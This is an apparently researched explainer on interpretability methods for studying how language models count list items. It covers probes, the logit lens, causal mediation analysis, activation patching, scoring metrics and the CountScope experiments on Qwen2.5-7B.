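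A good score on new lists does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found, either. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ridge probes with unpenalised ones in Llama-2-7B. The unpenalised probe had a prediction loss of 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on new data, so the overfitting was visible in the held-out test. In a simpler setting, the held-out test revealed no such problem, yet changing the network's state along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect on the output. *Molecules Meet Language* recommends ridge regression for prediction and unpenalised regression for finding a direction to steer along. *Pretty Linear Liars* gives a reason to doubt that advice, at least for language models.

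### Is it the count or the position?

In a list of repeated words, the count rises with token position. Each extra "apple" in Venkatesh's prompts moves the final token one place further from the start, so the position of that token alone would predict the count with an $R^2$ of 1. The network might encode the length of the text for reasons unrelated to counting, and a probe could read that instead of the count. The geometric comparisons have the same problem, since the third apple and the third peach share a token position as well as a count.

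Researchers can check for some errors of this kind with control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to find out whether a probe extracts information or memorises its examples (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026). Researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the vectors encode. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which studies counting letters in words, instead tests probes only on words that were not in the training set, so memorised answers don't help.

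Neither check removes the position problem. A probe that reads token position will pass both, because it doesn't rely on memorisation. Reporting a baseline fitted only to surface features would help, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does in a study of word categories. That baseline uses features such as a token's length and frequency but not its meaning. For counting, the features would have to include token position. In a plain list of repeated words, no probe could then beat the baseline, because position determines the count.

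The better remedy is to write prompts in which count and position vary independently. Ait Hou and colleagues have suitable prompts. In their example, eleven items take 11 tokens with common words, 31 with rare words and 49 with random strings, but their main probe results come from the common words alone. Venkatesh's equally long lists with and without a banana would also separate count from position, but Venkatesh did not fit probes to them.

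Partitioned lists offer another test. In the example with partitions of 5, 3 and 6, the third apples of the partitions are tokens 5, 15 and 21 of the list. A probe that outputs 3 at all three tokens cannot be reading the distance from the start of the list, but it might be reading the distance from the last bar. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to mix one-token and two-token words within a partition.

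Results also depend on where in the text researchers measure the model's predictions. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) tested how repeating a word affects a model's prediction of that word. Immediately after the repetitions, the model could still continue the pattern. But in a new sentence placed after the same repetitions, it predicted the word less strongly as the number of copies grew. Testing only one of these positions would have led to the wrong general conclusion about repetition.

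### The logit lens

A probe needs examples with known counts. The logit lens needs none, because it uses the model's own output layer. Researchers take the vector at some position after layer $l$, apply the model's final normalisation and multiply by the output matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{logits}^{l}_i=\mathrm{Norm}(x_i^{l})\,W_U$$

Applying the output layer to an intermediate layer's vector gives every token in the vocabulary a score, as if the network had stopped at that layer. Garcia did this for 500 prompts at all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and checked whether the highest-scoring number from 1 to 20 was the true count. If it were correct at a middle layer, the vector there would already point towards the right answer in the coordinates the output layer uses.

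Intermediate layers need not use those coordinates. In Llama-3.2-1B, Venkatesh's probe recovered the count from layer 1, but the logit lens's highest-scoring token was not a number until layer 13 of 16. A negative result from the lens therefore doesn't show that a count is absent. Qwen2.5 also splits two-digit numbers into two tokens, which is an obstacle because the lens scores only one token at a time.

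In both studies, Hasani and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable for numbers. The tuned lens, a variant that learns a translation for each layer, did no better, so they built CountScope, which works by intervention. Venkatesh and Ait Hou and colleagues had more success with the logit lens. One likely reason is that they applied it to the token just before the answer, where the model is about to write a number. At an apple in the middle of a list, the next token is a comma, so there's little reason for the vector to point towards "3".

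### From the records to a hypothesis

The attention maps led Hasani and colleagues to a three-stage hypothesis of separate counting, transfer to the written steps, and addition. The maps are better evidence for the routes between these stages than for the stages themselves. They don't show that the count restarts after a bar. In the example with 5, 3 and 6 apples, a head would attend to the last apple of the second partition in the same way whether the vector there encoded 3 or 8. The 2025 geometry results don't resolve this, because the lists had no bars. Attention to the written 5, 3 and 6 is expected if the model adds them, but a head that only tracks the format might attend to the same digits. Qwen2.5-7B might also do part of the addition without the written counts, as its mathematics-tuned counterpart apparently can.

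When an undisturbed model counts correctly, the number of apples, any latent count at the last apple and the written digit are all the same. Recordings of such runs, however many there are, can show that the three vary together but not which depends on which. To find that out, an experimenter has to intervene so that they no longer match.

Recordings are still a sensible way to begin, partly because they take little time and computation and leave the model undisturbed. Ait Hou and colleagues needed about five minutes per model to save the vectors for their probes, and about two more to fit a probe at every layer. They could run their behavioural tests and recordings on seven models within a working day on a single graphics processor. All 784 attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B can be recorded in one run, whereas blocking them one at a time takes 784 runs for each prompt.

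These observations suggest a hypothesis specific enough that experiments could disprove it. If it is right, erasing the vectors at the last comma and last apple of a four-item partition should make the model less likely to write 4. Blocking head 13 of layer 22 should harm the partial counts more than blocking most other heads. Replacing the vectors behind a written 4 with those behind a written 6 should raise the total by two.

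## What does causal mediation analysis measure?

Erasing the vector at the last apple, blocking head 13 of layer 22, or swapping the state behind a written 4 would change something inside the model without changing the list. The theory of what such a change measures comes from statistics and medicine, where the mediator, the variable between cause and effect, is usually something that happens to a patient.

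### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) discusses a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. So the drug can change a patient's health directly or through the aspirin. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

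Call the treatment $X$, the mediator $M$ and the outcome $Y$, and let $x^*$ stand for no drug and $x$ for the drug. $M_x$ is the amount of aspirin a patient takes on the drug, and $M_{x^*}$ the amount without it. Writing $E$ for the average over patients, Pearl defines the total effect, the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{TE}=E[Y_x]-E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\mathrm{NDE}=E[Y_{x,\,M_{x^*}}]-E[Y_{x^*}]$$

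$$\mathrm{NIE}=E[Y_{x^*,\,M_x}]-E[Y_{x^*}]$$

An ordinary drug trial measures the total effect. For the direct effect, patients get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, they don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as it would have led them to take. Pearl calls these effects natural because each patient takes an amount of aspirin they would have taken on their own, either with or without the drug. For a controlled direct effect, everyone takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin.

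In a counting experiment, $X$ is the list, which has three apples in $x^*$ and five in $x$. $M$ might be the vector at the last apple after layer 10, and $Y$ how strongly the model prefers "5" to "3". The indirect effect is the change in that preference when the model runs on the three-apple list but the vector at the last apple comes from a run on the five-apple list. This effect should be about as large as the total effect if the whole count passes through that vector, and close to zero if the model gets its answer some other way.

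It's tempting to treat the direct and indirect effects as shares of the total, but in general they don't add up to it. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing. The drug cures this patient, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect is 0, because without the aspirin the drug doesn't work, and the indirect effect is also 0, because without the drug the aspirin doesn't either. The relation that always holds is

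$$\mathrm{TE}(x,x^*)=\mathrm{NDE}(x,x^*)-\mathrm{NIE}(x^*,x)$$

The last term is the indirect effect of the opposite change, in which the patient stays on the drug and only the aspirin returns to its untreated level. That undoes the cure, so the term is −1 and the equation balances. In a linear system, reversing a change exactly reverses its effect, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total.

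The names of these effects vary between fields. Robins and Greenland defined effects of this kind in 1992 and, according to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), called them the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect before Pearl introduced the word "natural". *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) measures the indirect effect with the treatment switched on, so the two effects always sum to the total effect. For the aspirin patient, this indirect effect is 1, while Pearl's formula gives 0. Because of the same difference, experiments on networks can lead to opposite conclusions about a component, depending on the direction of the patch.

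### Running the same input again

Natural effects are hard to measure in people because they are defined using the same patient both with and without treatment. Researchers can't find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug without giving the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. They have to make assumptions instead, and *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* warns that these may be too restrictive for many health studies.

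There is no such gap with a network. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that an experimenter can produce the model's output under any intervention on the same input. The weights are fixed, so the same list produces the same vectors every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. The experimenter can run the list of three apples, run it again with one vector replaced, and attribute the whole change in the output to the replacement.

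Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a rerun establishes what one replacement would have done to one prompt, and that extending the result to other prompts takes further assumptions. They also point out that if two properties, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, always change together, the data cannot separate them. Counting has this problem too. Count and position rise together in a plain list, so an experimenter who replaces a vector does not know which of these properties changed the answer.

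### From gender bias to arithmetic

Vig and colleagues wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured the total effect as the relative increase in this ratio, here about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". Across all their prompts about professions, the total effect averaged 112 in the small GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained network of the same design, so the effect came from training rather than the architecture.

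Vig and colleagues also treated attention heads as mediators, using sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. Intervening on ten of the small model's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. The heads also worked fairly independently, since their separate effects added up to nearly the effect of changing them all at once. The direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a non-linear network. These results may not hold for counting.

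Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, applied the method to questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" Testing every neuron is impractical in a model with billions of parameters, so they used the outputs of whole attention and MLP blocks at each token as mediators. In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, they found large effects in the first MLP block at the two numbers, and at the last token in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20. They concluded that attention carries information about the numbers to the last token, where the later MLP blocks compute the result.

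That conclusion rests on a control experiment. A component might have an effect because it carries the numbers in the question or because it carries their sum, so Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. The effect of the MLP blocks around layer 20 fell sharply, as it should if they carry the sum, while the effect of the attention blocks stayed much the same. A similar test would suit partitioned lists, since partitions of 5, 3 and 6 have the same total as partitions of 4, 4 and 6 but different partial counts.

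### Activation patching step by step

Researchers usually measure indirect effects in a network by activation patching. Following the descriptions in Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, an experimenter would proceed like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as a list of five apples and a list of three.
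2. Run the model on the source prompt, here the five apples, and store the activation of one component.
3. Run the model on the target prompt, the three apples, and record its scores for "5" and "3".
4. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one and let the model compute everything after it.
5. Compare the scores from steps 3 and 4.
6. Repeat this for every component and for many pairs of prompts, and average the results.

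Step 4 is the network's version of giving an untreated patient the aspirin of a treated one.

Counting adds a complication because the two lists have different lengths. When Zhang and Nanda replace "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", they keep the number of tokens the same, so each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. A list of five apples with commas has nine tokens, and a list of three has five. If the experimenter matches the last apple in each list, she copies from token 9 to token 5. If she matches by position, she copies from token 5 to token 5, but both are the third apple, so the patch should do almost nothing. She has to decide which tokens correspond before she starts, and that decision includes part of her hypothesis.

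A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the parts of the model that process the person, but not those that represent the fact that the answer is a country. Likewise, patching between a prompt about five apples and one about three apples would miss a component that represents the fact that the question is about a number. Patching between prompts about three apples and three pears would find components that carry the word for the fruit but miss those that carry the count.

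The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose the experimenter wants to explain the answer 5. Copying an activation from the run with five apples into the run with three is a restoring patch, because it may bring back the 5. Copying in the opposite direction is a corrupting patch, because it may remove the 5. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising. In many studies one prompt is deliberately damaged, so it's obvious which direction restores. Here neither prompt is damaged, and a patch that corrupts the answer 5 may also restore the answer 3.

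### What to insert, and when

An experimenter can replace an activation with zero (zero ablation), its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input (an interchange intervention). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) finds all three in earlier work and cites an argument that the first two take the model too far from any activation it could really have. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer values from another input. They point out that zero has no special meaning for most components, and that erasing an activation removes everything it carries, including information about which language the text is in.

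In counting tasks, mean ablation can fail to show that a model depends on a vector. Over lists of one to nine apples, the average count is five. If the vectors for different counts lie roughly along a line, their average will be close to the vector for a list of about five. Replacing a five-item list's vector with that average could then leave the answer unchanged, even if the model depends on that vector completely.

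Researchers can also damage the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words, then restore one component at a time. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL and compared this method with swapping the words for similar ones. With noise, the peak effect of restoring MLP layers was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanism, which other distorted activations could also do.

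The effect of a patch also depends on when it is made. Hasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish online patching, which happens during the run and affects all later computation, from offline patching, which replaces stored activations afterwards. For example, a token in the question might copy the count from the last apple in layer 12. If the apple's vector is patched online in layer 10, the question token copies the changed count. An offline patch, made after the model has processed the whole prompt, leaves the old count in the question token. So if the answer doesn't change after an offline patch, the model may be relying on a copy made earlier.

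All of these interventions change a state, and every later component that reads it gets the new version. Sometimes the hypothesis is about the route information takes, for instance that particular heads carry the 3 from the last apple of the second partition to the place where the model writes it. Attention knockout tests this by preventing chosen heads from reading chosen positions. One way is to set the score $s_{i,j}$ to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight $a_{i,j}$ zero. The apple's vector doesn't change, and all other heads can still read it.

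A knockout also makes the head attend more to the tokens that aren't blocked, because its weights must still add up to one. If the experimenter blocks an apple that had a weight of 0.44 among 27 tokens, the weight on each other token rises from about 0.02 to 0.04. Vig and colleagues used a gentler intervention, which replaces a head's attention weights with those it has for another prompt.

Pearl argues that an experimenter cannot remove a direct effect by holding a variable constant, but can sometimes disable the path that carries it. In his example, a rule that forbids employers to ask about an applicant's gender leaves the gender unchanged but blocks one way it could influence the decision. Path patching applies this idea to networks by sending the replaced activation to only one chosen component, while all the others receive the original. Heimersheim and Nanda can use it to distinguish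 two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, component A influences the answer only through component B. In the second, A influences the answer directly, while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the result.

### Scoring the change

The simplest score would be whether the answer changes, but an answer often depends on many components, and each may move it only part of the way. Researchers therefore prefer a continuous measure. The most common is the logit difference between the source run's answer $r$ and the target run's answer $r'$:

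$$\mathrm{LD}=\mathrm{logit}(r)-\mathrm{logit}(r')$$

A logit is a token's score before the softmax. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so, ignoring the final normalisation, it adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. Its effect on a probability, however, depends on the starting probability. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

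To compare different prompts, researchers divide the change by the largest change they could expect. The result is the normalised recovery:

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{source}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means that it moved the preference all the way to that of the source run. A negative value means that the component pushes against the source run's answer. The formula becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ, because the denominator is then close to zero. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses only pairs of prompts whose logit differences are more than 0.5 apart. It also compares the right count with the average of two wrong counts instead of with a single wrong count.

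Hasani and colleagues use probabilities instead. Their Causal Influence score is

$$\mathrm{CI}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(P(\tilde r\mid C^*)-P(\tilde r\mid C')\big)+\big(P(r'\mid C')-P(r'\mid C^*)\big)\Big]$$

where $C'$ is the target run before the patch, $C^*$ is the same run after it, and $\tilde r$ is the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Take an invented example in which the source has five apples and the target three. The patch raises the probability of "5" from 0.05 to 0.65 and lowers that of "3" from 0.85 to 0.25. The first bracket is 0.60 and so is the second, which makes the score 0.60.

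The predicted answer $\tilde r$ need not be the answer of either run, and that makes the score useful for testing a specific algorithm. Suppose the model has written partial counts of 5, 3 and 6, and the experimenter replaces the vectors behind the 3 with those behind a 4 from a list whose own total is 20. If the model adds its written counts, it should now answer 15, which is neither the old total nor the source's. (In Qwen2.5, she would have to score the second digit.)

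Hasani and colleagues modelled their score on the one in Stolfo and colleagues, which divides each change by a probability:

$$\mathrm{IE}=\tfrac12\left[\frac{P^*(r)-P(r)}{P(r)}+\frac{P(r')-P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

Here $P^*$ is the probability after the patch. The division has a large effect when probabilities are small. The table gives the example above and two more invented cases. In all three, the source run gives "5" a probability of 0.90 and "3" a probability of 0.02. The recovery can be calculated from these figures because the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

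| Invented patch | P(5) | P(3) | Causal Influence | Recovery | Score of Stolfo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer to 5 | 0.05 → 0.65 | 0.85 → 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 7.2 |
| Makes "5" less unlikely | 0.001 → 0.02 | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 9.5 |
| Breaks the output | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.85 → 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 10.2 |

The second patch would have a Causal Influence score near zero, although it makes "5" twenty times as likely. A component like that could be one of several that together produce the answer. So a low score is weak evidence that a component plays no part, while a high score is better evidence that it can change the model's output. Stolfo and colleagues also checked their results using differences in log probability and reached the same conclusions, so the division doesn't seem to have misled them.

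The third patch is more worrying because all its scores are high, yet the model gives "5" and "3" a combined probability of only 0.10 and would most likely write something else. The scores rise because the patch destroyed the old answer, even though it hardly supported the new one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem with the logit difference and recommend looking at each answer separately. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) patched models that were following if-then rules and counted an answer as changed only if the two candidate answers kept a combined probability of at least 0.30. With that condition, inserting a random vector of the right length changed the answer in only about 2% of cases.

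Probabilities also make it harder to see components that lower the model's score for the right answer. If "5" starts at a probability of 0.05, a harmful component can lower that probability by at most 0.05, however much it lowers the logit. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can fail to detect such components in restoring experiments, and they recommend the logit difference partly for that reason.

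### Sufficient or necessary?

Suppose the last apple and the last comma both carry the count, and the model uses both. When a restoring or corrupting patch makes them disagree, its effect on the answer, if any, depends on how the model combines the two counts.

Suppose first that the model answers with the larger of the two numbers, which is plausible because Hasani and colleagues found models reporting the highest count reached anywhere in the text. In the list of three apples, both carriers hold a 3. Restoring only the apple to 5 makes the model answer 5, so the apple looks decisive. In the list of five, corrupting only the apple to 3 leaves the comma at 5, and the model still answers 5, so the apple looks irrelevant.

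If the model answers 5 only when both carriers hold a 5, the results are reversed. Restoring the apple alone has no effect because the comma still holds a 3, but corrupting the apple alone stops the model from answering 5. In the table, 1 means that the patch has the full effect and 0 means that it has none.

| How the model combines the carriers | Restore one | Corrupt one | Restore both | Corrupt both |
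|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough for a 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed for a 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR and AND gates. A restoring patch tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the answer back when the rest of the run is unchanged, and a corrupting patch tests whether the component is necessary to keep the answer. Neither result implies the other. In Pearl's terms, the restoring patch measures the natural indirect effect, and the corrupting patch measures the indirect effect of the reverse change. The aspirin patient is an AND gate, which is why the ordinary indirect effect was 0 and the reverse one was not. In the OR gate, the direct and indirect effects of the apple are both 1, so their sum is twice the total effect.

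This can mislead anyone who searches for components one at a time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes an automatic search that uses restoring patches on an AND gate. Restoring the first component changes nothing, so the search drops it as irrelevant. Restoring the second then has an effect, because the first is still restored, and the search keeps only the second. If it had started with the second component, it would have kept only the first. Corrupting patches have a similar problem with an OR gate, because corrupting either carrier alone has no effect. The experimenter then has to corrupt both together or use restoring patches instead. OR gates also matter in practice, because real networks contain backup heads that take over when another head fails.

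A successful restoring patch can also reveal little about where the count is computed. A component in a late layer has already received everything that earlier layers computed in the source run. If the experimenter copies the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer, the model must give the source run's answer, whatever route the count took. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring can succeed at any one cross-section of the route, while corrupting should have an effect all along it, provided there is no backup. Knowing the earliest layer and position at which a patch works is therefore more useful for locating the count than knowing that it works somewhere.

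A complete test of the last apple and the last comma would restore and corrupt each of them separately and then both at once. Joshi and colleagues point out that even when intervening on a set of components changes the answer, the result supports a claim about that intervention on the tested prompts and does not rule out that another set of components would have the same effect.

### What a full scan costs

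Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, so patching every head separately takes 784 runs for each pair of prompts. Adding one source run and one target run makes 786, or 78,600 for a hundred pairs of prompts. Testing both directions raises the total to 157,000. These figures assume that the experimenter patches each head at all positions at once. To find out at which of 27 tokens each head matters, she needs 21,168 patched runs per pair of prompts in each direction. To look for redundant heads, she would have to patch them two at a time, and 784 heads form 306,936 pairs.

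Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units and then looking more closely where there is an effect. Patching all the heads together, one layer at a time, takes 28 runs, and testing each head in the five most promising layers takes another 140. But the components inside a large unit may cancel one another. In Gemma-3-12B, Thavarasa and Sukumar patched all the heads in a band of twelve layers and recovered only 0.09 of the logit difference. Patching ten chosen heads from the same band recovered 0.58, so an experimenter who tested only the whole band would probably have given up on it.

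Gradient approximations, such as attribution patching, avoid most of the runs. Instead of inserting the source activation, the experimenter estimates what would happen if she did:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LD}\approx\left(a_{\text{source}}-a_{\text{target}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a}$$

The gradient on the right, which she takes from the target run, gives the change in the logit difference for a small change in the activation $a$. One backward pass computes it for all heads and positions at once. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two ordinary runs, so the whole scan, including the source and target runs, takes about as much as four runs instead of 786. For a hundred pairs of prompts, that is about 400 runs instead of 78,600.

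The gradient estimate assumes that the effect changes linearly between the target activation and the source activation, but attention often doesn't respond linearly. If a head already gives a token a weight of 0.99, a small change in the score moves the weight by only about 0.01 per point. A patch that lowers the score by 10 points would remove almost all of the weight, but the estimate would predict a loss of about 0.1. The estimate also misses the same effects as a restoring patch, because at an AND gate a small change to one carrier does nothing while the other is still wrong. It makes sense to use the estimate to choose a few dozen heads and then run actual patches on them in both directions.

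## Where does the model hold the count while it reads the list?

If Qwen2.5-7B keeps a running count as it reads a list of apples, the vectors at the apples or commas should contain that count, and copying one of them into another prompt should transfer it. Hasani and colleagues built CountScope to run this test in 2025 and used it again on partitioned lists in 2026.

### How CountScope reads a number

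Reading the fifth apple of a list takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the list and store the vectors at the fifth apple.
2. Write a blank counting prompt, which contains a placeholder item and then asks how many of it there are.
3. Run the blank prompt with the stored vectors in place of the placeholder's own.
4. Look up the probability that the model gives to each number as its answer.

The blank prompt doesn't contain the other apples or the commas. So if "5" gets a high probability, the fifth apple's vectors are enough to make the model answer 5. The experimenter can copy the vectors from every layer or only some, and doesn't have to train anything. CountScope is a specialised form of Patchscopes, an earlier method that inspects a vector by patching it into a different prompt.

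Hasani and colleagues used this method because the logit lens and the tuned lens gave noisy results for numbers, although they found the logit lens effective for concrete concepts. They publish no accuracy figures for either lens, so it's hard to tell how noisy the results were. Both lenses decode a vector as a prediction of the next token, which in the middle of a list is a comma. Training doesn't help the tuned lens, because it is trained to match the model's final prediction at the same position. In the blank prompt, the next token should be a number, and the model's later layers convert the vector into one.

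CountScope is a causal method, but it intervenes in the blank prompt rather than the original run. Decoding a 5 from the fifth apple shows that its vectors can produce a 5 in the blank prompt, but the model could have got its original answer from other tokens without using that 5. The blank prompt also always calls for a number, so the model will give one even if the vector contains none. With a single placeholder, the default answer may well be 1, so a decoded 1 at the first apple is weak evidence. A 7 at the seventh apple is stronger evidence because it is very unlikely to be a default.

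### Erasing the list, the question or one apple

Patching the original list gives more direct evidence. Hasani and colleagues put the question after the list, so that the answer could depend on the list tokens or on the later question tokens, which could have gathered the count. Zeroing the vectors of the whole list lowered the probability of the right number by 0.73 on average, but zeroing the question lowered it by only 0.03. They also inserted vectors from a list of a different length. The Causal Influence score for the other list's number was 0.61 when they replaced the list and 0.02 when they replaced the question. These were offline patches, so when the list changed, the question tokens kept anything they had already copied from it, but any such copies did not preserve the answer.

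The 0.73 probably belongs to a parallel experiment on images. Hasani and colleagues reported 0.65 for text and 0.73 for images in the first version of the paper, then swapped them in the later version. The drops for each list length in their supplement also average 0.65 for text. The contrast with the question is large either way.

Zeroing only the last item lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.95, more than zeroing the entire list did. The way the drops were averaged must explain part of this. When Hasani and colleagues zeroed the whole list, the drop was 0.00 for one item, 0.07 for two, 0.68 for three, and between 0.56 and 0.99 for longer lists. In a list of one, the last item is the whole list, so zeroing it should have no effect either. Even if the drop were 1.00 at every other length, the average over lists of one to nine items could not exceed 0.89. The 0.95 must therefore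 come from a different selection of lists or a different set-up, and the paper doesn't specify which.

The tokens that remain may explain the rest. If the experimenter erases the whole list, no apple token holds a count, so the model has to guess or rely on the question tokens. If she erases only the fifth apple, the fourth still holds a 4, which competes with the right answer.

A swap experiment gives this some support. Hasani and colleagues replaced the vectors of a list's last item with those of the last item in a longer or shorter list. If a list has five apples and the new vectors come from the end of a list of eight, the model tends to answer 8. If they come from a list of three, it tends to answer 4, the highest count left. The researchers conclude that the model answers with the highest latent count in the text instead of copying the number at the last item. When the prompt asked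 the question first, the answer this rule predicts had an average probability of 0.59 with one item replaced and 0.91 with two. When the question came last, as in the erasure experiment, those figures fell to 0.13 and 0.31, so the rule is only a tentative explanation of the 0.95.

### A number at every item

CountScope finds a number at almost every token of the list. The table gives its results for Qwen2.5-7B when the question comes first. Each cell is the average probability of the expected number. An item's expected number is its place in the list, and the expected number for the comma after it is one higher.

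| Place in list | Item, all identical | Item, all different | Comma after it, all identical | Comma after it, all different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
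| 9 | 0.84 | 0.12 | – | – |

On identical items, the readings stay accurate up to nine. On lists such as "apple, peach, orange", they deteriorate after the third item, and from the fifth item on the most likely reading is always 5. The commas are more dependable than the items in both kinds of list. (The first comma is an exception and gives 1.)

A list of five apples therefore has a 5 at both its last apple and its last comma. Yet erasing the apple but not the comma removed almost all of the right answer's probability. The prompts may have differed, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the model doesn't always fall back on a number that CountScope can find.

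Other experiments show that the commas do matter. Hasani and colleagues replaced the vectors at every comma with those from the first comma, as if the list had only just begun at each one. For identical items, this lowered the probability of the right total by 0.26 in lists of three, by 0.83 in lists of five and by at least 0.97 in lists of six or more. The altered commas evidently mislead the model, but it can count without any commas. When there were no separators, Qwen2.5 counted 97 to 100% of lists of identical items correctly. Llama3 managed only 19 to 25%, so it seems to rely on separators much more.

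### Does the next apple continue the count?

Even with a number at every apple, the model could still produce its answer by adding up all the apples when it reaches the question. Hasani and colleagues tested whether it does by making a list begin with the wrong number.

Take a source list of six apples and a target list of five. The experimenter copies the vectors of the last two source apples, with the comma between them, over the first two apples of the target. She does this online, so the model computes the vectors of the other three apples after the replacement. The third apple in the target then carries a 7 instead of a 3, and if the count continues through the fourth and fifth apples, the answer should be 9. With $k$ replaced items, the prediction is

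$$\tilde r = N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k$$

The answer of 9 favours a running counter, because to reach it the model has to add the three untouched apples to the 6 before them. A model that adds up the apples at the end would still count five, and one that reports the highest number present, without updating it along the way, would answer 6.

The table gives the average probabilities for Qwen2.5-7B after the patch, along with the Causal Influence score.

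| Order and items replaced | Predicted total | Target's own total | Causal Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first, 1 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Question first, 2 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Question first, 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Question last, 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Question last, 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Question last, 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The prediction does very well when the question comes first and two or three items are replaced. The lower score for three items is misleading. The probabilities of 1.00 and 0.28 add up to more than one, so the predicted total and the target's own total must sometimes be the same number. This happens when the source list has exactly three items, because the patch then replaces 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 3. Without those pairs, the patch appears to have worked every time.

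When only one item is replaced, the predicted total has a probability of 0.00, so the score of 0.23 comes entirely from a drop in the old answer's probability. This is hard to reconcile with Hasani and colleagues' conclusion that the counter is memoryless, meaning that each update depends only on the most recent count. If the counter were memoryless, a single apple that encodes a count of 6 should be enough to make the next count 7. The next count seems to depend on at least two recent items and the comma between them.

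The most important of these tokens differs between models. With two items replaced, copying only the apples in Qwen2.5 gives the predicted total a probability of 0.58, and copying only the comma gives 0.23. In Llama3, the comma has the larger effect, at 0.41 compared with 0.17 for the apples. Copying both together raises the probability to 0.82 in Qwen2.5 and 0.70 in Llama3.

Dai and Fan found a similar effect with a larger window. They replaced the vectors of the last eight to twelve items of a sequence with those from another sequence, then let the model read further items. The total continued exactly from the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases with gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 with gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 with gpt-oss-120b. Sham replacements and replacements with the same count changed nothing. The effect also seems to extend to written counting, since *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*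 (2026) reports that moving a counter state between the items of a model's written trace changes which item the model looks up next.

The weak results with the question last are harder to interpret. A model that reads the list first has no instruction to count yet, so it may not keep a reliable running total and may instead form a total when it reaches the question. The evidence for a running counter comes mainly from prompts with the question first, and the stepwise prompts of the 2026 study also put their instructions before the list.

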